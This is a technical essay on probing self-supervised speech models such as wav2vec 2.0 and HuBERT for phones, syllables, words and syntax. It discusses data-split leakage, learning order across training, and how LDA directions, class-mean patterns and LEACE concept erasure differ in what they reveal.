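The types also differ in length, from a single phone in VV to six in CCCVCC. The table shows how accurate a classifier could be with a few such cues, if it detected them perfectly and picked one type whenever several remained possible. The calculation uses equal numbers of tokens per type, as in the study.

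| Cues available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Number of phones | 30% |
| Number of phones, and whether the vowel is long or short | 50% |
| The same, and whether the vowel is schwa | 60% |
| The same, and whether the syllable starts with [s], a consonant and [r] | 70% |

Real vectors would provide these cues less reliably. For example, duration is only a rough guide to the number of phones, and averaging the frames removes most direct evidence of duration. The first two cues also help define a type, since the study counts a long vowel as VV, and a probe that used them would have learned something true about syllables.

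The number of phones and the vowel length don't capture the order of consonants and vowels, which is the most distinctive part of syllable structure. For example, CVVC and CCVV both have two consonants and a long vowel, so a classifier given only the phone count and vowel length can't distinguish them.

Comparing with the non-speech baseline only partly deals with this, because a model trained on Dutch probably represents schwa and [s] better than one trained on environmental sound. It could score higher on syllable types just because it represents phones better.

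### Parts of speech and word endings

According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), the main difficulty with part-of-speech probes is that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical class, so a probe may predict the class just by identifying the word. The form-disjoint split rules this out for the Dutch words, since the probe can't have learned that *huis* is a noun if *huis* is only in the test set.

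The split allows related word forms in both the training and test sets. For example, *loopt* ("walks") can be in the training set and *lopen* ("to walk") in the test set, so a probe could recognize *lopen* as a verb because it begins like *loopt*. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) used a stricter split for English idioms. It trained its text probe on 21 verb-noun phrases and tested it on seven others, and in its main split no verb appeared in both sets. The equivalent for Dutch would be to keep all forms of a word in the same set.

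Endings are another cue. Many Dutch verb forms end in [t], and many adjectives end in schwa before a noun. These endings aren't reliable, because infinitives and many plural nouns also end in schwa (with or without an [n]), but with only four classes, even a weak cue could raise a score above chance.

Neighbouring words can also help the probe identify a word's part of speech. A noun often follows an article, and a Transformer layer's vector for the noun may contain traces of the article. Linguists define parts of speech partly by the positions in which words occur, so a layer that combined a word with its context in this way would have some grammatical information. But that wouldn't show that the layer stores the part of speech with the word itself.

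The labels come from spaCy, a program that tags text automatically. Its documented accuracy for Dutch is 95%, so a few words probably have the wrong class.

### Words and recordings on both sides

De Heer Kloots and colleagues ruled out several shortcuts by using one reader, equal numbers of tokens and only syllables from longer words. But they do not mention the syllables' source words or the recordings when they describe the splits.

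If *gestraft* supplies [strɑft] in both the training and test sets, the syllable-form probe can use traces of the preceding syllable. The syllable-type probe has a subtler version of this problem. *Wonderlijk* ("strange") contains two of the CVC forms, [dər] and [lək]. A form-disjoint split could put [dər] in the training set and [lək] from the same recording in the test set. Their vectors would be similar partly because the syllables were neighbours.

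Having the same recordings in both the training and test sets matters mainly when categories are unevenly spread over the recordings. Tokens of [t] occur everywhere, so the sound of a particular session hardly helps to identify them. But if a word is common in only one audiobook, a probe could recognize it partly by how the reader sounded or how the microphone was set up during that book. Assigning whole audiobooks, or at least whole segments, to either the training or the test set addresses this problem.

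Splits need even more care when a probe classifies single frames. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained a linear probe to identify 8,217 English words from individual frames, with five-fold cross-validation. They don't say whether they kept all frames of a token in the same fold. If they assigned frames to folds at random, most test frames would have a neighbour from the same token in training, 20 milliseconds away. The probe could then identify a word by matching the recording, without generalizing to other recordings of that word.

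Accuracy reached somewhat more than 90% in the best layers. That is high for such a large vocabulary in a few hours of speech. Many words must occur only once, so if each token were kept whole, any of these words in the test set would have no training example. Splitting by recording would show whether the high accuracy depends on dividing tokens between the training and test sets.

When a split holds out speakers, the same words can still appear in both training and test data. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied African American English, in which speakers often drop the last consonant of words like *test*. They used 6,760 tokens and kept training and test speakers apart. To limit memorization, they capped each word at 400 tokens, half with the consonant and half without. For the capped words, the word's identity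 doesn't predict whether the consonant is present.

Mojarad and Tang's second experiment tested whether the [n] that remains after reduction still indicates which consonant is missing, [t] or [d]. They trained a probe on reduced tokens and tested it on full ones. Here the word does determine the answer, because *and* always has [d] and *went* always has [t]. They capped each word at 100 tokens but don't mention holding words out. A probe that recognized *and* from its other sounds would succeed even if the [n] had no trace of the missing [d].

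*How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress in English* (2025) trained networks to predict whether stress falls on the first or last syllable. It used recordings of 201 words for training, 24 others for tuning and a further 24 for testing, so the main test measures whether the networks can find stress in words not used in training or tuning.

### How much new speakers lower the score

Several recent studies have compared random and speaker-disjoint splits. He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, trained a small version of HuBERT to identify six foreign accents in English. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated published emotion recognition experiments, including one that used a frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small trained classifier. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) compared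 the splits on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words.

| Task | Speakers | Random split | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 24 | 100% | 81.4% |
| Emotion (RAVDESS) | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Emotion (EMO-DB) | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Emotion (SAVEE) | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% |
| Spoken commands | over 2,000 | 92.5% | 93.1% |

In the accent data, each accent has four speakers and each speaker has one accent, so a probe can identify the accent by recognizing the speaker, just as it can label the Dutch syllable [sxaː] as CCVV by recognizing that syllable. Even the speaker-disjoint score may overstate accuracy in other conditions. An accent classifier that He and Beigi reproduced with a random split scored 99.8% on its own corpus and 44.5% on others.

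Emotion is different because every actor recorded every emotion, so knowing the actor does not by itself reveal the emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drop in scores to memorized speakers, but the classifier more likely learned how each actor sounds when angry or sad. Part of the drop also comes from having fewer voices to learn from. SAVEE has four speakers, and the strict split reserves one for testing and another for tuning, which leaves two for training.

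Speech Commands showed no loss. *WAXAL* (2026) trained speech recognition for African languages and kept over 94% of its improvement after removing speaker overlap in 13 languages. Phones and words are more like these tasks than like accents, because every speaker uses nearly all of them. A random split may therefore overstate a phone score only slightly when there are many speakers. The risk is greater with only a few speakers, because a probe can learn each person's [aː] separately.

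### A stricter test of syllable structure

A better test would compare syllable types that have the same C and V slots in a different order, such as CVVC with CCVV, or CVVCC with CCVVC. Dutch also has pairs of syllables with the same phones in a different order. The second syllable of *helaas* ("unfortunately") is [laːs], and the first syllable of *slapen* ("to sleep") is [slaː]. *Beraad* ("deliberation") ends in [raːt], and *tranen* ("tears") begins with [traː]. An unordered list of phones is the same for both syllables in each pair, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

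Each type would need more than five forms, perhaps 20, so that every test set has several forms per type. Each vowel should occur equally often in both types, and researchers could also select tokens so that the durations match. They could then hold out a vowel, for example by fitting the probe to syllables with [aː] and [eː] and testing it on syllables with [oː]. All syllables from the same word or audiobook segment would go in the same set, either training or test.

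A syllable's position within the word also needs balancing. If most CVVC syllables end words and most CCVV syllables begin them, a probe could separate the two types by the neighbouring pause or word.

The control labels can account for cues that remain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a useful example, although it concerns text. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, when copied into another run of the model, leads to the right answer. States from earlier positions in the text do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls. A similar control for syllables would shuffle types only among forms with the same number of phones and the same kind of vowel.

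The main difficulty is getting enough data. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) tried to repeat its analysis of English plurals on about five hours of speech that neither the model nor the probe had been trained on. When it required at least five occurrences of each word, *hearts* was the only regular, unambiguous noun plural left. Recordings of a single Dutch reader might not contain 20 forms for the rarer syllable types. Some types also have no suitable partner. Dutch onsets with three consonants nearly always begin with [s], so no choice of words could separate CCCVCC from that sound.

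## What the probes show across layers and during training

De Heer Kloots and colleagues applied their five LDA probes to every layer of six models: two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-iteration HuBERTs and two second-iteration HuBERTs. They analysed every 1,000th training step up to 100,000.

They also used four other measures. Acoustic alignment compares the distances between tokens in a layer with the distances between their MFCCs, and semantic alignment compares the distances between words in a layer with their distances in fastText. An ABX test measures whether homophones can be distinguished by their representations in a layer. A syntactic probe predicts each sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it grammatically depends on.

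The two models of each design gave very similar results, so differences between designs are unlikely to come from the random starting values.

### Where each unit separates best

The table gives the peaks after 100,000 steps.

| Unit | wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT | Second-iteration HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | early layers, before syllables | late, still high in the last layer |
| Syllable form and type | after phones, before layer 7 | late, still high in the last layer |
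| Word form | layer 7 | late, still high in the last layer |
| Part of speech | layer 7 | before the other units, lower in the last layer |

In wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT, the layers where probe scores peak are ordered by the length of the units. Parts of speech are much more abstract than word forms, but both are properties of whole words and both peak in layer 7. De Heer Kloots and colleagues therefore think this order mostly reflects timescale, meaning how long a stretch of speech the model has to combine. Comparing syllable forms with syllable types could test this further, since they have the same length but differ in abstraction. But the score for types may partly measure how well individual forms cluster, so similar profiles would be hard to interpret.

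Probe scores fall in the last layers of these models. De Heer Kloots and colleagues attribute this to the training task, which requires the last layers to match a target that is close to the sound. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has discarded the phone or word. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) point out in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* that a Transformer can also move information between frames. Some of it may end up outside the frames that researchers average.

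### What the second iteration changes

Second-iteration HuBERT predicts clusters of vectors from the first iteration's sixth layer, so its last layers need much of the information in that layer. That would explain why phones, syllables and word forms remain well separated through the final layer.

The second iteration also had higher peak scores than the first on every probe except acoustic alignment. It can't simply have copied this structure from its targets, which were clusters from the first iteration's sixth layer. That layer did no better than the non-speech baseline on parts of speech and dependency trees, but the second iteration separated both better than any layer of the first did.

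The second iteration's results might also be due to more total training, because its targets come from a model already trained for 100,000 steps. To test this, Huo and Dunbar's 2025 study of English models trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 steps, as many as its two HuBERT iterations combined. The layer profile of wav2vec 2.0 still resembled that of a first HuBERT iteration. A third HuBERT iteration raised the correlation with words again and left the correlation with phones about the same. The correlation with speaker identity in the last layers fell with each iteration.

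### The order of learning

For each checkpoint, de Heer Kloots and colleagues took the score of the best layer. The smooth curve they fitted to these scores is an S-shaped sigmoid:

$$f(x)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(x-b)}}+c$$

Here x is the training step, c is the level before the rise, a is the size of the rise, b is the step at which half the rise is complete, and k sets how steep the rise is.

In wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT, acoustic alignment reached its maximum first, after a steep rise in the first 10,000 steps. Phones, syllables and words followed as a group, and parts of speech and dependency trees came last. The order doesn't run strictly from concrete to abstract, since semantic alignment and homophone test scores sometimes levelled off before word forms did. In second-iteration HuBERT, the curves were closer together, and phones and syllables, the units that the first iteration's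 sixth layer represents best, reached their maximum first.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues compare probes by when they reach 95% of their maximum score, which favours probes that already score well before training. A score that starts at 60% of its maximum reaches that mark after 87.5% of its rise, compared with 95% for a score that starts at zero. If learning slows exponentially at the same rate for both, the first reaches the mark in about 30% fewer steps. This may exaggerate the lead of acoustic alignment.

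Testing parts of speech on new word forms makes the probe's task harder. But this alone probably doesn't explain why parts of speech emerge late in training, because syllable types are also tested on new forms and develop along with phones and words. This comparison is imperfect because the syllable-type score may reflect individual forms. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that parts of speech and dependency trees require context from beyond the word, which the models may learn to use only later. Models may also need to distinguish words before they can learn how words combine. To test this, the researchers propose suppressing word-form information throughout training and checking whether syntax still develops.

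The layer profiles took shape between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and changed little afterwards. Most scores levelled off before 100,000 steps. The researchers continued training the wav2vec 2.0 and second-iteration HuBERT models to 200,000 steps, but excluded one HuBERT that had become unstable. The extra training barely improved the scores, except those for dependency trees, which rose in all three remaining models.

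Speech recognition also improves more slowly later in training. After further training to transcribe Dutch, the wav2vec 2.0 models got 48% of words wrong on audiobooks when they started from the 10,000-step checkpoint. The error rate was 19 to 20% when they started from the 100,000-step checkpoint and 18% from the 200,000-step one.

### What the non-speech baseline rules out

The non-speech baseline is a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on environmental sound, also for 100,000 steps. The Dutch-trained wav2vec 2.0 overtook it at about 10,000 steps on most linguistic probes, but at about 25,000 for parts of speech and 50,000 for dependency trees. The Dutch-trained model's scores also rose before these points, but no more than the baseline's.

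A lead over the baseline can't come from acoustic resemblance between tokens alone, because the baseline receives the same recordings. It also can't come from the architecture, filling in masked audio, or the number of tokens, categories and dimensions.

The crossing for dependency trees comes late partly because many words depend on a neighbour, so a simple chain linking each word to its neighbours gets part of each tree right. The non-speech model's trees resemble this chain more than the correct trees. The speech-trained models eventually matched the correct trees better than the chain.

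The baseline is demanding. Orhan, Boubenec and King, who trained it, found in *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* (2025) that exposure to speech did not seem to improve wav2vec 2.0's ability to detect abstract patterns in sound sequences. The baseline was also trained on some speech, which *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 8% of the environmental recordings. That would be 72 of the 900 hours.

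But its training was short. According to NDEM, the group that distributes these models, many of them stop at 100,000 steps instead of the original 400,000 because computing resources were scarce. This doesn't affect the comparison at 100,000 steps, since the Dutch models had trained for just as long at that point.

Beating the baseline shows that speech in the training data matters, but not that the speech has to be Dutch. The 2025 Dutch study could test whether the language matters because it included English and multilingual models. HuBERT differs from the baseline in both its training recordings and its training task, since the baseline used wav2vec 2.0's task, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A HuBERT trained on environmental sound would be a closer match.

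### Untrained networks and plain acoustic features

In 2023, *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* tested such a HuBERT, one trained on speech, and one with random weights. It also tested log-mel features, which give the energy in 80 frequency bands.

The test used English stop consonants such as [p] and [b]. The [p] in *speak* lacks the puff of air of the [p] in *peak* and sounds much like the [b] in *beak*. But linguists assign the [p] sounds in *speak* and *peak* to one phoneme, a class of sounds that distinguishes words. One probe had to group the consonant in *speak* with the one in *peak*, by phoneme, and another had to group it with the one in *beak*, by sound. A third group of sounds that also followed [s] kept the probes from succeeding just by detecting the [s].

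When the probes could use all dimensions, both trained models reached ceiling in the middle layers, so the test couldn't show any benefit of training on speech. The untrained network did worse than the trained ones but better than chance. It had learned nothing about stops, so the paper attributes its above-chance performance to high-dimensional random projection. The untrained network turns the sound into hundreds of random mixtures, and a linear probe can often find a combination of them that separates two groups.

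The trained models differed once the researchers kept only the largest principal components, 16 for the speech-trained and untrained models and 8 for the model trained on other sounds. The speech-trained model then did best. Even with 16 components, probes on the untrained network could separate consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones, while log-mel features did poorly on both distinctions. Part of a speech model's lead over log-mel features may therefore come from its architecture.

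LDA can also benefit from random mixtures of the input, so an untrained network would probably separate Dutch phones to some extent. The non-speech baseline accounts for this because it has the same number of dimensions, and it is a stricter control than an untrained network because it has also learned about sound in general. A nearly untrained model would be easy to add as another control, since de Heer Kloots and colleagues saved a checkpoint at each of the first 100 training steps.

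Plain acoustic features are harder to compare using silhouette scores. The MFCC vectors in the Dutch study have 20 numbers, so LDA could find at most 20 directions for the 37 phones, instead of the 36 possible with larger vectors. Silhouette scores tend to be higher in fewer dimensions, which would favour the MFCCs. Classification accuracy would be a fairer measure for this comparison.

Untrained networks can also show whether the architecture produces the layer profiles. In their 2022 comparison of 11 models, Pasad and colleagues found that the vectors of randomly initialized models changed little from layer to layer. So the rise and fall of scores across layers must come from training.

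### Why a steady score doesn't mean steady directions

De Heer Kloots and colleagues refit LDA at every layer and checkpoint, so the scores show whether phones are separable at each checkpoint but not whether the model has reorganized how it represents them. If [t] and [d] differed along one direction at 40,000 steps and along an unrelated one at 80,000, LDA would find the right direction both times and the learning curve would be flat. The curves also use the best layer at each checkpoint, which could change too, although this is less of a concern late in training, when the layer profiles are stable.

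A direct test is to fit LDA at one checkpoint and apply the projection, without refitting, to held-out tokens at another. This works within a training run because each of the 768 numbers comes from the same unit of the network throughout. Silhouettes based on Euclidean distance don't change if all vectors shift together or grow by the same factor, so a large drop would mean that the distinctions had moved to other directions or that more variation had appeared along the old ones. Testing every pair of 100 checkpoints would give 10,000 scores. If the scores were high for all pairs after 50,000 steps, the directions would have settled by then.

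The same test can compare neighbouring Transformer layers, because each layer adds its result to its input, so the dimensions partly keep their meaning. Dimensions don't correspond between models with different random starting values, so the test can't compare those models.

Another approach measures the angles between two discriminant subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. For two subspaces with p dimensions, Orhan and colleagues define alignment as

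$$A=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The alignment is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of p dimensions each, in a layer of d dimensions, have an average alignment of p/d. In a 768-dimensional layer, the chance level would be about 0.05 for phones, 0.13 for syllable forms and 0.32 for word forms. Orhan and colleagues measured about 0.04 between subspaces for meaning and syntax in the text model Llama 2. Each subspace had 200 of 5,120 dimensions, so random subspaces would have about the same alignment.

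LDA directions can turn even if the category means don't move. In the earlier two-category example, LDA's weights were (0.05, 2) because the variance along the first axis was 100. If further training reduced that variance to 1, the weights would become (5, 2), which is the difference between the means. The direction would turn by 67 degrees with both means unchanged. Researchers should therefore also compare the subspaces that contain the category means.

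Researchers also need to know how much the directions vary by chance, which they can estimate by fitting LDA to two separate sets of tokens from the same checkpoint. Half of the 1,850 Dutch phone tokens would barely be enough to invert S_W, so this estimate would require shrinkage or more recordings.

### Layer profiles from other methods

Several studies of base-size English models have found similar layers for words. A dash in the table means the comparison does not include that unit.

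| Study | Measure | Model | Phones | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasad and colleagues, 2021 | mutual information | wav2vec 2.0 | peak in layers 6–7 | similar to phones |
| Huo and Dunbar, 2025 | CCA | HuBERT, first iteration | steep fall after layer 9 | peak in layers 6–7 |
| Huo and Dunbar, 2025 | CCA | HuBERT, second iteration | no steep fall | peak in layer 9 |
| Huo and Dunbar, 2026 | linear classifier | wav2vec 2.0 | – | peak in layers 7–8 |
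| Huo and Dunbar, 2026 | linear classifier | HuBERT | – | peak in layers 9–10 |
| Orhan and colleagues, 2026 | distances between vowels | wav2vec 2.0 | peak in layer 9 | – |

The agreement on words makes it unlikely that the peak in layer 7 is specific to LDA, Dutch or one reader's voice. CCA is weaker support than the other methods because it finds the same directions as LDA. The mutual-information score is more independent because Pasad and colleagues first grouped the vectors without using labels, into 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words. They then measured how much information a token's cluster gives about its label.

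The later peak in HuBERT also fits Pasad and colleagues' comparison of 11 models. Phone and word information peaked in the middle layers of models trained to predict targets close to the sound, and in higher layers of models trained to predict clusters derived from a hidden layer.

The methods' results agree less for phones. In the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 models, phones peak earlier than words, but in the English base model that Pasad and colleagues tested in 2021, the two curves have similar shapes. They also tested a larger, 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 trained on 60,000 hours. Its phone information peaked around layer 11 and again around layers 18 and 19, with a dip in between, where word information was high. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours had no dip, so they attribute it to the amount of data. The layer order in the Dutch models, which were trained on 831 hours, might therefore change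 with much more training data.

### Learning order in English models

Orhan and colleagues also followed wav2vec 2.0 through training, training it on English audiobooks and testing it on synthetic speech. They fitted a linear map into 200 dimensions so that distances between tokens matched linguistic distances. For vowels, the target distance was the number of articulatory features that differ. For nouns, it was the number of steps between two meanings in WordNet, a database that links words to broader terms. For syntax, it was the number of links between two words in the dependency tree. They scored the map by the correlation between predicted and target distances on test data.

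The trained model's best correlation for vowels was about 0.75, compared with 0.2 for an untrained network. Models trained on French, music or environmental sound also did poorly. The training language mattered more here than in the 2025 Dutch study, where it gave only a modest advantage for phones. One possible reason is that matching the distances among all English vowels requires more than separating individual phones, many of which other languages share.

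Vowels came first in training, followed by noun meanings and then syntax. Syntax also came last in the Dutch study, and in both studies its scores kept improving after other scores had levelled off. Orhan and colleagues didn't test word forms, so their results can't show whether phones and word forms develop together, as they did in the Dutch study.

The position of noun meanings is uncertain. The base model's correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the same model trained on environmental sound and 0.29 for a text model. Orhan and colleagues conclude that acoustic cues explain most of the score. For example, *dog* and *hunting dog* are close in meaning but also sound similar because they share a word.

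The studies differ on how far apart the stages are. In the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 model, parts of speech overtook the baseline after 2.5 times as many steps as phones, and dependency trees after five times as many. Orhan and colleagues report that each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before. They also report that vowel structure emerged at about 90,000 steps. Two further tenfold increases would come to 9 million steps, but their longest training run was 400,000, so the tenfold ratio and the 90,000-step figure must refer to different points on the learning curves.

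## Whether the discriminant subspace is where the model keeps the category

The angles between discriminant subspaces show how a model arranges its categories only if those subspaces have a special role in the model. LDA finds directions from which a probe can decode the category, but this doesn't show that the model keeps the category only there.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure the two claims separately. Retention is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the part of each vector inside the subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only what is left after the subspace has gone. If the columns of a matrix U have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the subspace, the two parts of a vector v are

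$$v_{\text{in}} = UU^\top v, \qquad v_{\text{out}} = v - UU^\top v$$

High retention shows that the category is readable from the subspace. A researcher also needs low leakage to show that the subspace contains all of the information about the category.

### Keeping and removing phones in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied these measures to layer 11 of HuBERT, which earlier research had found best for phonetic tasks. They labelled single frames of English audiobook speech with 39 phones. They estimated each subspace on five hours of speech from 40 speakers, then trained the classifiers on four hours from 40 other speakers and tested them on another 100 minutes from that second group. A good result therefore requires the subspace to work for new speakers, though not for new phones.

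They compared five ways of finding a subspace, along with random directions:

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (the classifier's weights) | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| LDA | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| LEACE (a method for erasing categories) | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Class means (PCA on the phone means) | 76.6% | 29.6% |
| Covariance between vectors and phone labels | 76.6% | 29.6% |
| Random directions | 57.9% | 87.6% |

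A classifier given the full layer gets 87.8% of frames right, and one that always guesses the most common phone gets 7.8%. A subspace that contained all the phone information would have 87.8% retention and 7.8% leakage.

Removing the LDA subspace lowers accuracy by only 1.8 points, and the rest of the layer gives better results than the LDA subspace alone. Removing the class means, which span a subspace of about the same size, lowers accuracy by 58 points.

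Five hours of speech contain about 900,000 frames, so too little data can't explain the high leakage. Leakage is also high outside speech. Naowarat and colleagues tested the text model BERT on short biographies labelled by gender. A classifier identified the gender 99.3% of the time from the single LDA direction alone, and 99.0% of the time after they removed that direction.

LDA also retains less phone information than logistic regression. One likely reason is LDA's pooled estimate of the spread, which logistic regression doesn't use.

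### Filters and patterns

The direction that best reveals a category is usually different from the direction between the category means. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the first a filter and the second a pattern. They wrote about brain recordings, where researchers often mistook large classifier weights for a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. Researchers could make the same mistake with the hidden layers of a speech model.

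Suppose that two of a layer's numbers, x₁ and x₂, both increase with loudness, but only x₁ also depends on whether the phone is [t] or [d]:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n + \text{slight noise}$$

Here s is −3 for [t] and 3 for [d], the loudness n has a variance of 1, and the slight noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. LDA gives almost exactly the direction x₁ − x₂, which cancels out the loudness and leaves only s and the slight noise. The weight on x₂ is therefore about as large as the weight on x₁, although x₂ on its own contains no information about the phone.

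Projecting out x₁ − x₂ leaves the direction at right angles to it, which is

$$x_1 + x_2 \approx s + 2n$$

The means of [t] and [d] are still 6 apart there, and the standard deviation is 2. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the means gets about 7% of cases wrong. If the researcher instead removes the x₁ axis, along which the means differ, only x₂ is left, and the classifier can only guess.

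| Subspace | Errors inside it | Errors after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (x₁ − x₂) | practically 0% | 7% |
| Pattern (the x₁ axis) | 0.1% | 50% |

The HuBERT results have the same form. The filters are better for reading the phones, and the patterns are better for removing them.

Naowarat and colleagues interpret high retention together with high leakage as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the category can be read from more than one subspace. This is also true in the example, but it doesn't imply that the layer stores the phone twice, since only x₁ depends on s. The phone remains readable because removing a filter removes only part of the difference between the means.

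Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning filters into patterns. For LDA, it amounts to multiplying each direction w by the total scatter of the tokens. Since S_B w = λ S_W w, the product is

$$(S_W + S_B)\,w = \left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) S_B\, w$$

and S_B w is always a combination of the differences between the category means and the overall mean. The patterns of all N − 1 LDA directions therefore span the same space as those differences. With two categories, the pattern is simply the difference between the two means. Filters and patterns coincide if the layer's numbers are uncorrelated within categories and all vary by the same amount, which is unlikely in a real hidden layer.

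Haufe and colleagues simulated data from 64 measurement channels to test how well patterns and filters recovered the signal's true arrangement across the channels. In each of 100 data sets, the signal made up 10% of the data, a distracting signal 60% and noise 30%. Patterns correlated with the true arrangement at 0.96 to 0.99. Filters from logistic regression correlated at only 0.44, or up to 0.76 with regularization, which penalizes large weights. The filters also varied much more between data sets, because they depend on the noise as well as the signal. This is another reason to compare category means when testing whether training has reorganized a model's phones.

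### How LEACE removes a category

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reads a category with filters and removes it along patterns. For two categories whose means differ by δ, it replaces a vector v with

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{w^\top (v-m)}{w^\top \delta}$$

where w is the LDA direction and m is the overall mean. In the example, this replaces x₁ with x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₂. Both numbers then contain only loudness and slight noise. Removing the x₁ axis would also have erased the phone, but it would have discarded the information about loudness in x₁.

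This explains why some of the percentages for HuBERT are so similar. LEACE and LDA read the phones with the same directions, so their retention is nearly equal (82.6% and 82.5%). LEACE and the two methods based on class means remove differences along the same directions, so all three have 29.6% leakage.

Another way to compute LEACE is to rescale the layer so that it varies equally in every direction, project out the category orthogonally, and undo the rescaling. In the rescaled layer, filters and patterns span the same subspace, so removing the LDA directions there also removes the category. An invertible rescaling doesn't change how well LDA can separate the phones, but it changes which directions are orthogonal. The high leakage of the LDA subspace therefore depends partly on the layer's original coordinates.

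*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers trained with any of the usual losses, including logistic regression, can do no better than a classifier that ignores the vectors if and only if all category means are equal. In that case S_B is zero, so LDA has nothing to maximize. Removing the space that the category means span (at most N − 1 dimensions) always makes the means equal on the data used to calculate them, even with an untrained network or shuffled labels, so low leakage on those data is not evidence about the model.

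Low leakage on new data is more informative. HuBERT's 29.6% leakage shows that phone means calculated from 40 speakers don't exactly match those of 40 others. The classifier had about 720,000 training frames, enough to exploit small differences that the erasure had missed. Still, leakage is only 27% of the way from the most-common-phone baseline to the full layer's accuracy, compared with 98% for LDA. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the LEACE analysis in every layer of HuBERT, retention stayed close to the full layer's accuracy and leakage hardly changed.

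*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two categories have equal means, the tokens of one can still tend to score higher than those of the other along some direction. For example, suppose [t] always has the value 0 along a direction, while [d] has the value −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of tokens correctly if the two phones are equally common. LDA would miss this distinction completely, and the proof's guarantee doesn't cover it.

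Iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, shows how inefficient it is to remove filters. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the classifier's weights, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. In the LEACE paper, 20 rounds of this removed 360 dimensions from BERT's representations, but classifiers could still predict the 18 part-of-speech tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

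### What an LDA fit can support on its own

High leakage doesn't undermine the comparisons between layers and checkpoints that de Heer Kloots and colleagues made with LDA. If held-out phones form clearer clusters in one layer than in another, the fitted directions separate them better in that layer, whether or not other directions could also separate them.

The N − 1 discriminant directions are enough for the separation observed, but it would be wrong to call them the model's phone directions, since other sets may do nearly as well. The directions found also depend on the classifier. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that logistic regression on perfectly separable data moves towards the direction with the widest gap between the categories. That direction depends on the few tokens closest to the boundary, whereas LDA uses the means and spread of all tokens.

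The weights of an LDA direction don't show which of a layer's 768 numbers carry the category, because a large weight may only cancel out loudness, the speaker's voice or a neighbouring sound. Researchers can find the numbers that change with the category by looking at the patterns, which they can compute from the category means without fitting anything.

A right angle between a filter and another direction can also be misleading. In the example, loudness changes x₁ and x₂ together, so its direction is at right angles to the filter x₁ − x₂. The right angle arises because LDA fits the filter to cancel loudness, so it isn't evidence that the layer keeps loudness and phones apart. The difference between the phone means is at 45 degrees to the loudness direction. Tests for separate subspaces should therefore use patterns, as Choi and colleagues did for voicing.

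Researchers still define subspaces by classifier weights. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a study of text models, takes the leading N − 1 directions of a classifier's weight matrix as the subspace of a concept with N classes. In HuBERT, nearly all the phone information could still be read from the part of the layer outside such a subspace. The paper's framework would also work with a subspace found another way, such as from class means.

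*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of vision networks, gives each concept a decoding direction for detecting where it occurs in an image and an encoding direction for changing how strongly it is present. These have the same roles as filters and patterns, respectively.

### Phones and speakers at right angles

The idea that speech models keep different kinds of information in separate subspaces came from research on phones and speakers. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied models that learn by predicting upcoming frames. They reasoned that speaker and phone vary independently, so an efficient model should represent them in separate directions. They averaged the frames for each of 40 speakers and for each of 39 phones, then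 applied PCA to the two sets of means.

In the largest model, the researchers compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with its closest phone direction. The average cosine was 0.13. Random directions in the model's 512 dimensions would give about 0.11, so the speaker and phone directions were nearly as unrelated as random ones. Removing all 40 speaker directions raised a speaker classifier's error from 0.45% to 82.3%, but raised a phone classifier's error only from 25.2% to 25.4%.

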